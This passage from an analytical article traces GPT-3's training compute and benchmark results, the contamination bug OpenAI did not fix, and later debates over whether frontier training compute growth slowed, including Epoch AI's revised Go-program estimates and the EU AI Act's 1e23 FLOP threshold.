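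The increase also looks smaller when compared with OpenAI's earlier work outside language modeling. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI Five, the company's Dota 2 program, took 6.7e22 FLOP on 1,536 processors. GPT-3 took less than five times as much compute.

### What the extra compute bought

The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is a good baseline for judging the effect of the additional compute. It was trained on the same mixture of text as the full model, but with 1/132 of the compute. Its training took 2.38e21 FLOP, about a quarter more than GPT-2's.

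OpenAI's compute law predicts that 132 times the compute lowers the loss by about 22%. Brown and colleagues compared their models with a law of this kind and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it after extending it by two orders of magnitude. This was evidence for the law because GPT-3 had come close to the point where OpenAI expected its laws to break down. The 22% is only approximate for these two models because the smaller one was well below the size that OpenAI's rule recommends for the compute used to train it.

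The lower loss mattered mainly because it also improved the model's abilities. Brown and colleagues mostly tested these with in-context learning, in which the model's input contains a description of a task and often some worked examples, and its parameters do not change. The input contains no examples in the zero-shot setting, one in the one-shot setting, and usually between 10 and 100 in the few-shot setting. Earlier models such as BERT and T5 had needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples for each task.

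Across 42 tests, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size and few-shot scores rose faster, so the larger models were also better at using examples in the prompt.

The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2. GPT-2 is close to the 1.3-billion-parameter model in size and compute but was trained on different text. CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage, and Penn Treebank is a collection of text that predates the modern internet.

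| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 35.8 | 20.5 | – |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| CoQA, score out of 100 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |

Some of these gains come from changes in the training text. GPT-2's developers had tried to remove non-English text, while 7% of GPT-3's training text was in other languages, which must have helped with French.

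Examples helped on LAMBADA by making clear that the missing word always ends the passage. Without them, a language model may predict a word that continues the sentence. GPT-2's developers had dealt with this by filtering out common words. Brown and colleagues instead showed GPT-3 several short passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the right word. This raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat Turing-NLG's 68.0% using less than a third of Turing-NLG's compute, so some of the progress on LAMBADA came from better prompting.

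TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, showed the clearest benefit from size. Accuracy rose smoothly from the smallest model to the largest, which suggests that larger models store more facts. The largest got 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them. T5-11B had scored 50.1% after fine-tuning on the questions, and a system that could look up answers in Wikipedia had scored 68.0%. But on Natural Questions, which asks for finer details, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, below the 34.5% of a fine-tuned T5-11B.

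On arithmetic, most of the improvement came between the last two sizes. These are the few-shot results:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition or subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
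| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

The smaller models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter one, did poorly on all of these. The loss had fallen smoothly throughout, so it couldn't be used to predict that three-digit sums would suddenly become possible somewhere in this range. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and when GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1.

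OpenAI asked about 80 people per model to distinguish the model's short news articles from ones written by humans. People were right 62% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not fall steadily as models grew. It was 61% for the 350-million-parameter model, about the same as for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### What barely improved

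On some tests, 132 times the compute made little difference. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 got 49.4% right, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and every smaller model scored about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-3 did better on the hardest part of the test, but closed less than half the gap between guessing and the best existing system.

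Both tests involve comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and Brown and colleagues suggest that a model that uses context from both directions, as BERT does, might be better at this. If they are right, the weakness comes from GPT-3's design, and adding compute would be an inefficient way to fix it.

No model of any size could reliably spell a reversed word forwards, and GPT-3 succeeded only 0.4% of the time. It removed stray punctuation from inside words correctly 67% of the time. Such tasks are harder than they look because GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are whole words or large pieces of words, rather than as individual letters.

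Fine-tuned models also remained far ahead on many standard tests. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, against 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and about 89 for T5-11B. It had used roughly 1,100 times BERT-Large's training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and almost ten times T5-11B's. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it saw only 256 SuperGLUE examples while BERT-Large had learned from 125,000. But a company with plenty of examples for one task would have done better with the smaller model. The compute had produced a model that could attempt many tasks without training for each, but it was not yet the best choice for most of them.

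### The bug OpenAI could not afford to fix

Training text collected from much of the web may include the questions and answers later used to test the model. OpenAI tried to remove anything that overlapped with its tests from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in the filter left some overlaps in. Retraining the model would have taken another 148,000 GPU-days, and Brown and colleagues say the cost made it infeasible.

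OpenAI measured how much overlap between the tests and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, it made a "clean" version without any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and original versions. In a quarter of the tests, more than half of the questions were flagged as possible overlaps, yet most scores hardly changed. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, but GPT-3's score on it changed by less than half a percentage point.

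Two results were marked with an asterisk as doubtful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 29% of the questions were suspected of being in the training text, and the score fell by 3 percentage points without them. The score of a model 25 times smaller fell by a similar amount, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the suspect questions may have been easier. On the Winograd test of what pronouns refer to, 132 of the 273 questions were in the training text in some form, and the score fell by 2.6 points without them.

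The method could miss memorisation that inflated a score if the clean questions happened to be easier. Brown and colleagues think this is unlikely, because so many tests showed a change close to zero and the small models showed the same pattern.

OpenAI dropped the tests based on Wikipedia because almost all of their material was in GPT-3's training text and no clean version was possible. These tests included WikiText-103, the benchmark on which Nvidia and Microsoft had reported their progress beyond GPT-2, so GPT-3 has no score comparable with theirs.

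## June 2020 to 2026: the models that followed and the dispute over the trend

GPT-3 held the record for language-model training compute for about fifteen months, roughly as long as OpenAI had taken to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The model that broke the record in August 2021 used only about a fifth more compute. Analysts have since disagreed about whether growth in compute had stalled, slowed or continued at much the same rate. Their answers depend partly on DeepMind's Go programs of 2017, whose compute figures Epoch AI has since revised down by a factor of hundreds.

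### The fifteen-month record

The compute totals in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1e23 | 1× |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 3.7e23 | 1.2× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6e23 | 2.7× |
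| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 6.3e23 | 2.0× |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5e24 | 8× |

Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, may not have broken GPT-3's record for training compute. Its estimated total is only about 18% higher than GPT-3's, and even Epoch AI's best confidence rating allows for an error of a factor of three. If the estimate for Jurassic-1 is a little too high, GPT-3 kept the record until Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG two months after Jurassic-1.

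Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The counting rule implies that 8.6e23 FLOP would train it on about 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3 was trained on. Its developers put all the extra compute into a larger model, as OpenAI's scaling laws recommended. Under the later Hoffmann rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model with about 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens.

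Gopher came two months after Megatron-Turing NLG but used less compute. The counting rule gives 5.0e23 FLOP for its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. This is a fifth below Epoch AI's figure, but both estimates put Gopher between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. PaLM, which came almost two years after GPT-3, was the first model in the table to use more than three times GPT-3's compute.

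### More parameters, less compute

Parameter counts kept rising during the pause in training compute growth. In June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, Google described GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters. In January 2021 it described Switch, a language model with 1.6 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models. GShard sends each token to at most two experts in a layer and Switch sends it to one, so almost all the parameters are unused for any given token.

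The compute totals below are from Patterson and colleagues' paper on carbon emissions.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, compared with GPT-3 | Compute, compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 600 billion | 1.3e22 | 3.4× | 0.04× |
| Switch | 1.6 trillion | 8.2e22 | 9× | 0.26× |

Between May 2020 and January 2021, the record for parameters therefore rose ninefold while the record for compute did not move.

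Google also trained an ordinary dense model to compare with GShard, and the two show that parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. According to a comment by alexlyzhov, the 600-billion-parameter GShard took 22 TPU core-years, while the dense model, with only 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5, almost eleven times as much.

The FLOP totals in the same comment, 2.4e21 for GShard and 2.6e22 for the dense model, are too low. Multiplying the factors that alexlyzhov lists gives totals ten times higher. The calculation also repeats the mix-up of cores and boards from the Meena estimate, which doubles the totals and partly offsets the first error. The totals can be checked against Meena, which used about 1.1e23 FLOP on 2,048 cores over 30 days, or 168 core-years. At the same rate per core-year, GShard would have used 1.4e22 FLOP, close to Patterson and colleagues' figure, and the dense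 model would have used 1.5e23.

If that is right, Google trained a translation model in mid-2020 with about half of GPT-3's compute, only for comparison. This would have been the second-largest training run for a language system up to then. The comparison gave Google a reason to prefer mixtures of experts, since GShard translated better in Google's tests and took much less compute to train.

### Why the record lasted

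GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, so a wait before the next record was likely. If the record had grown 4.2-fold a year from T5-11B, Epoch AI's later estimate for the frontier as a whole, it would have reached GPT-3's total in about May 2021. At that rate it would have reached 5.8e23 FLOP by October 2021, and Megatron-Turing NLG exceeded that, so the jump to GPT-3 and the pause after it cancel out within two years. If the trend is instead measured from Meena, GPT-3 was only about five months early, and the pause is harder to dismiss as a return to normal growth.

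People at the time suggested several causes for the apparent slowdown. An anonymous commenter replied to alexlyzhov that research budgets are finite and that nobody had yet shown that a model like GPT-3 could earn back its cost. alexlyzhov also passed on a suggestion from the writer gwern that disruptions in chip supply might be temporarily slowing everyone down. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a report in which Lohn and Musser attributed the slowdown to a combination of cost, chip availability and engineering. Lohn and Musser projected training costs from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that such growth could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun.

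Cost is a good explanation for why nobody did a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's, which alexlyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. But it doesn't explain why nobody trained a model slightly larger than GPT-3, which would have cost slightly more. Several companies could afford that, and newer chips were making training cheaper, as Meta showed when it trained OPT-175B for about $2 million.

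A chip shortage could have prevented a training run of GPT-3's size at companies that still had to buy the hardware, but not at Google or Microsoft, which already had enough. Supply may still have limited how far anyone could go beyond GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 4,480 GPUs. If these were A100s, which have 2.5 times the V100's peak speed, their combined peak was only about 10% higher than that of the 10,000-GPU machine Microsoft announced in 2020.

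Engineering probably accounts for part of the delay. Nvidia's software for combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism came out in April 2021. Before then, a company that wanted to copy GPT-3 had to write much of this software itself. At the speed Nvidia's paper reported for 3,072 GPUs, training Megatron-Turing NLG would take about 20 days and training GPT-3 about a week. Megatron-Turing NLG followed six months after the paper.

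Google had the chips and the software, so its most likely reason was doubt about dense models or greater interest in other designs. It spent 2020 and early 2021 on mixtures of experts, which promised better results for the same compute. This evidence is circumstantial because it shows what Google could have done and what it did instead, but not how it decided.

### Stalled, slower or unchanged

alexlyzhov argued in April 2021 that the fast growth OpenAI had reported in 2018 ended at about the time of OpenAI's post. The method was simple. alexlyzhov placed estimates for seven later models on OpenAI's chart and looked at the highest points. There had been about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the comparison put GPT-3 at only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017.

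In a post, alexlyzhov estimated that a return to OpenAI's trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. That seems too low, because if compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the record in April 2021 would have been about 8e26 FLOP, or roughly 2,500 times GPT-3's compute.

This argument depends on only two models, so the errors in alexlyzhov's estimates for Meena, GShard and AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft program) do not affect it. But the result depends heavily on which two models are compared. AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than almost every other model in 2017, so growth measured from it looks slow.

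Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, split those from 2010 on into two groups, and fitted a separate trend to each. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months for 72 "regular-scale" models and every 9.9 months for 16 "large-scale" models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and were 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. On this view, OpenAI had measured a short period in which companies moved from regular-scale to large-scale models, and alexlyzhov had measured the slower growth within the large-scale group.

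The weak point is the selection of large-scale models. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition, then used a statistical measure to check that each was unusually large for its date. They say they are not confident in the distinction between these and other models. With 16 models, the 9.9-month doubling time is also uncertain, and its range is 7.7 to 17.1 months. In a variant with 19 models, the range is 7.9 to 25.6 months. They acknowledge that the apparent slowdown could be noise.

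In 2024, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI dropped the two groups. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, a definition that takes no judgement to apply once the compute totals are settled. It then fitted several growth curves to these models: a steady exponential, an exponential whose rate changes once, one that also jumps when its rate changes, and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. It compared the fits using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

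A trend with a change in growth rate fit the data clearly better than steady growth. Epoch AI prefers to summarize frontier compute as growing 4.2-fold a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), more slowly than before. The change could have come at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. This fit excludes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because they used most of their compute to play games that generated training data. Including them lowers growth after the change to 3.3-fold a year.

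Epoch AI also looked at language models alone. Training compute for notable ones grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, and a constant growth rate described the trend best. Among the ten largest at any time, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year. The best estimate for the date of that change is June 2020, a month after GPT-3.

| Analysis | Sample | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
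|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | About 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 12× |
| alexlyzhov (2021) | OpenAI's, plus 7 | 2018–2021 | Over 3 years | Under 1.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI (2024), without the two Go programs | Running top ten | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
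| Epoch AI (2024), with them | Running top ten | 2018–2024 | 7.0 months | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI (2024), language models | Running top ten | 2020–2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0× |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. alexlyzhov asked when the record rose, which depends on a single model at each end of the period. Epoch AI's top-ten trend measures how fast the leading group grew, so one very large run affects it less. The record could have stalled for the fifteen months after GPT-3 while frontier compute grew about fourfold a year, if other developers were catching up with GPT-3.

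Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could expand them quickly at first. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. It would fit the arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to wait for a machine before it could do a training run of GPT-3's size.

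### The missing compute of the Go programs

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first two models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, according to an April 2024 report by Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2018 analysis implies about 1.5e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. An early version of Epoch AI's dataset put AlphaGo Zero slightly above GPT-3, in which case it would have held the record for all AI systems from October 2017 until Jurassic-1.

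An August 2026 copy of the table lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20, lower than before by factors of at least 290 and 150 respectively. AlphaStar, from October 2019 and now listed at 1.1e23, replaces them as the first model above 1e23.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a reason. None of the three entries in its *Changelog*, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, concerns the Go programs. A likely explanation is that the new figures leave out the games.

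These programs learned by playing against themselves. To choose one move, the program ran its neural network on hundreds of possible positions, about 800 in the case of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. It then used the finished games to adjust the network. Learning once from a position takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use as much arithmetic as three forward passes, while producing the position took about 800 forward passes. Leaving out the compute used to play the games would therefore lower the total by a factor of roughly 270, and AlphaGo Zero's total fell by a factor of 230, from about 1.5e23 to 6.5e20.

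The entry for AlphaZero supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI now lists it at 1.1e20 FLOP on 5,064 processors. That many chips running at the peak speed of a TPU v3 could do that much computation in three minutes, but AlphaZero trained for hours, so the total can cover only a small part of what the processors did. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a total can come from either hardware time or the number of training updates. For a Go program, the second method would leave out the computation used to play the training games.

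The table does not seem to use one method throughout. It still lists AlphaGo Lee, the version from January 2016, at 1.9e21 FLOP, which is now about three times the figure for the far stronger AlphaGo Zero. That is hard to believe, and the older programs probably still have their old estimates.

AlphaStar's new total of 1.1e23 FLOP is also doubtful. According to a comment under alexlyzhov's post, DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPU v3 chips each. At 33% of peak speed, that comes to 5.9e22 FLOP, the figure Robi Rahman gave in the same thread. Reaching 1.1e23 would take 61% of peak speed, or extra work not mentioned in the comment. AlphaStar may therefore have been slightly below 1e23 rather than slightly above it.

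The right figure for AlphaGo Zero depends on the purpose. The old figures, which include the computing used to play the games, are better for measuring how much computing companies were willing to use. The games were part of the training run, DeepMind needed the chips to play them, and the program could not have learned without them. The European Union's AI Act similarly includes the generation of synthetic training data in its definition of training compute. The new figures, which leave out the games, are closer to those for language models in one respect, because nobody counts the effort of writing the text used to train GPT-3.

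The choice changes several conclusions:

| | AlphaGo Zero at 1.5e23 FLOP | AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, AlexNet (2012) to AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Doubling time, AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 (2020) | 29 months | 3.5 months |
| GPT-2's compute, compared with AlphaGo Zero's | 1/80 | 3× |

With the old figure, compute grew very fast until 2017 and then almost stopped growing. With the new one, growth was moderate until 2017 and then sped up to almost exactly the rate OpenAI had announced in 2018. If the new figure is correct, alexlyzhov's conclusion is wrong, and so is OpenAI's measurement of the earlier years. Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend would also lose two high points near its start and would probably be steeper.

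Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2-fold growth would not change, because that fit already excluded both programs. Its separate result for language models never included them, so it would not change either. The 3.3-fold alternative uses the old totals and would have to be recalculated.

### Whether language models were catching up

Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of language models before mid-2020 to catching up. Developers of Go and video-game programs had already shown that much larger training runs were possible, so language-model developers could expand quickly until they reached the same level. After that, their runs could grow only as fast as the frontier.

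At the end of 2019, the largest game-playing systems had used more training compute than any language model. T5-11B, the largest language model by that measure, had used 3.3e22 FLOP, while OpenAI's Dota 2 program had used 6.7e22 and AlphaStar between 5.9e22 and 1.1e23. Five months later, GPT-3 had used about three times AlphaStar's higher figure. Language models overtook game-playing systems between those dates, whichever total is right for AlphaGo Zero.

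The two sets of figures differ on how far language models started behind game-playing systems. With the old totals, a factor of about 80 of the 165-fold growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 only matched what DeepMind had already done, and the remaining factor of two was new. With the revised totals, GPT-2 matched AlphaGo Lee and exceeded AlphaGo Zero. Training compute for both games and language then grew quickly during 2019, and games were ahead by a factor of two or three at the end of the year, which is too small a gap to account for much of the 165-fold rise.

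The old figures suit this question better because catching up was possible only once large clusters and the budgets for them existed, and DeepMind's chips were just as busy whether or not a database counts the Go games. Still, one company's Go programs are weak evidence for a "frontier". Nobody else had used nearly as much compute in 2017, and OpenAI, which had no access to DeepMind's machines, needed Microsoft's money and a new supercomputer before it could catch up.

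The statistics give the idea moderate support. For the ten largest language models, a slowdown fits much better than steady growth, but it could have happened at any time between April 2019 and December 2021. A slowdown alone fits as well as a slowdown with a jump, but growth afterwards is 5-fold a year in the first case and 6.7-fold in the second. Notable language models of all sizes show no clear slowdown, as one would expect from catching up, since only the largest models had reached the frontier and the others still had room to grow.

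### How much the endpoints matter

A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two. All the rates below use Epoch AI's totals.

| From | To | Growth | Months | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 165× | 15 | 59× | 2.0 months |
| GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 | 1.2× | 15 | 1.1× | Over 5 years |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7× | 16 | 2.1× | 11 months |
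| GPT-2 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 450× | 32 | 9.9× | 3.6 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 67× | 34 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 1,600× | 62 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

The first two rows cover equal periods before and after GPT-3, but the growth rate in one is more than fifty times the rate in the other. Measuring from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG leaves GPT-3 out of the calculation and gives growth of 9.9-fold a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's rate for notable language models.

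The choice of endpoints matters less over longer periods. Epoch AI tested its trend by projecting fourfold annual growth forward from GPT-3. The projection gives 1e25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4e25 that December, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2e25 and 5e25. The projection is too high for the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was above the later trend. It gives 2e24 for October 2021, more than twice Megatron-Turing NLG's total, and 4e24 for April 2022, 1.6 times PaLM's.

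This test is easier to pass than a real forecast, because Epoch AI already knew about GPT-4 when it chose the growth rate. It also calculated the growth rates someone could have known in June 2020, which were 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold a year, depending on the sample. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8e24 or 7e25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4's compute falls between these figures, but the higher one is almost nine times the lower.

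Better chips also contributed far more after GPT-3 than before it. Epoch AI lists 200,000 chips for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and 10,000 for GPT-3, a factor of 20. If xAI used chips like Nvidia's H100, each had about eight times the V100's peak speed. Twice GPT-3's utilisation and a run about five times as long would account for the rest of the 1,600-fold increase. The number of chips is still the largest single factor, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also describes it as probably the main driver since 2018. The calculation would change if GPT-3 was trained on only part of Microsoft's machine.

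### What 1e23 FLOP means now

In 2020, only a few companies could train a model with 1e23 FLOP. By April 2024, Epoch AI had found 81 such models and another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had not published enough to tell. Companies had built 71 of the 81 on their own, and universities had built two. The United States accounted for 43 and China for 19. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) raised the count to at least 324, and a 2026 copy of the database marks 521 of its 3,731 models as possibly above 1e23 FLOP. The counts use different standards of proof, so comparing them somewhat exaggerates the growth.

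The April 2024 report gives conflicting figures for how many models passed 1e23 in 2020. Its summary gives 11, while the main text gives two and names only Meena and GPT-3. The report's other totals fit two better. It counts 81 models in all, with 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, which leaves 18 for all other years. Two of those were the Go programs. If 2020 had 11, only five would remain for 2021 and the first three months of 2024 together, and Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and Gopher account for three of those. The 11 may be a running total up to the end of 2021. Google's dense translation model would be a third for 2020, if models trained only for comparison are included.

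Renting the hardware for 1e23 FLOP has become cheap by the industry's standards. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 70,000 hours, which would cost $210,000 at $3 an hour. At the same rate, GPT-3's whole training run would cost about $660,000. It would take a little over an hour on 200,000 H100s, the number listed for Grok 4.

Grok 4's total of 5.0e26 FLOP is the largest in the August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table, but it is a rough estimate. The same table gives 3.5e26 for its predecessor, Grok 3, while *Compute-intensive models*, another table of such estimates, gives 4.6e26. xAI increased its compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 by 43% or by 8%, depending on which figure is right. Leading developers now rarely publish enough to calculate a total, so larger runs may well be missing from every table.

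In July 2025, the European Commission gave the 1e23 FLOP threshold a legal use in its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose under the AI Act. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act itself sets a higher threshold, 1e25 FLOP, to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and their providers have stricter duties.

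By these criteria, GPT-3 would be a general-purpose model, but GPT-2 would not, because its training compute was about one-fiftieth of the threshold. AlphaStar would not qualify regardless of its compute, since it produces neither language nor images. Meena generates language, but plausible estimates of its compute run from 7.8e22 to 1.1e23, so whether it met the threshold would depend on the method of calculation.
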